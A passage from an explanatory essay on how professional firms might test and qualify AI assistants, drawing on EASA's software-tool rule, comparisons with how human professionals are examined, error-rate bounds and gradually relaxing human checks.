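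EASA's rule for software tools is more immediately useful to other professions. In its conference paper, EASA advises that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. A law firm could adopt the same rule. An assistant that suggests cases for a lawyer to read would need little testing, while one that enters deadlines in the firm's diary without a check would need much more. The firm could not treat looking up every citation as full verification, because that would not reveal an exception the assistant had left out.

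### Do human professionals ever face such tests?

Professionals pass exams and work under supervision, then spend decades advising on situations that no examiner tested. Nobody gives a newly qualified solicitor 300 questions on limitation periods to calculate an upper bound on their error rate. It can seem unreasonable to ask for more from a model, especially if it makes fewer mistakes than the person who would otherwise do the work.

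Some professionals do face tests of this kind, although the objection holds for most lawyers and doctors. Airline pilots need a separate qualification for many types of aircraft, and regularly practise in a simulator for emergencies that most of them will never meet.

An exam is better evidence of a person's abilities than of a model's, because we have long experience of which human abilities go together. A solicitor who can explain when a limitation period starts can probably also read an unusual clause, and will usually realise when a case involves a jurisdiction where they have never practised. The same inference is riskier for a model. GPT-4, for example, could count 30 letters but not 29. A model's mistake can also spread further, because thousands of firms may be using the same model.

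This justifies testing models more thoroughly than people, particularly on rare cases, but not demanding that they make no mistakes. People also misjudge unfamiliar work, as three lawyers at Pinsent Masons did when they let an invented rule through. The fairest comparison would be to give the same 300 questions to the solicitors who would otherwise answer them. If they got 12 wrong and the assistant got three, the firm would have a good reason to use the assistant for those kinds of question, even though the upper bound on its error rate would be about 2.6%.

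Firms also give trainees more responsibility gradually, and they could treat an assistant similarly. At first, a lawyer would check every answer and record the errors by type of question. The firm would then relax the checks only for types with a long enough clean record. It would have to test those types again whenever the supplier changes the model, whereas a trainee's record remains useful for years.
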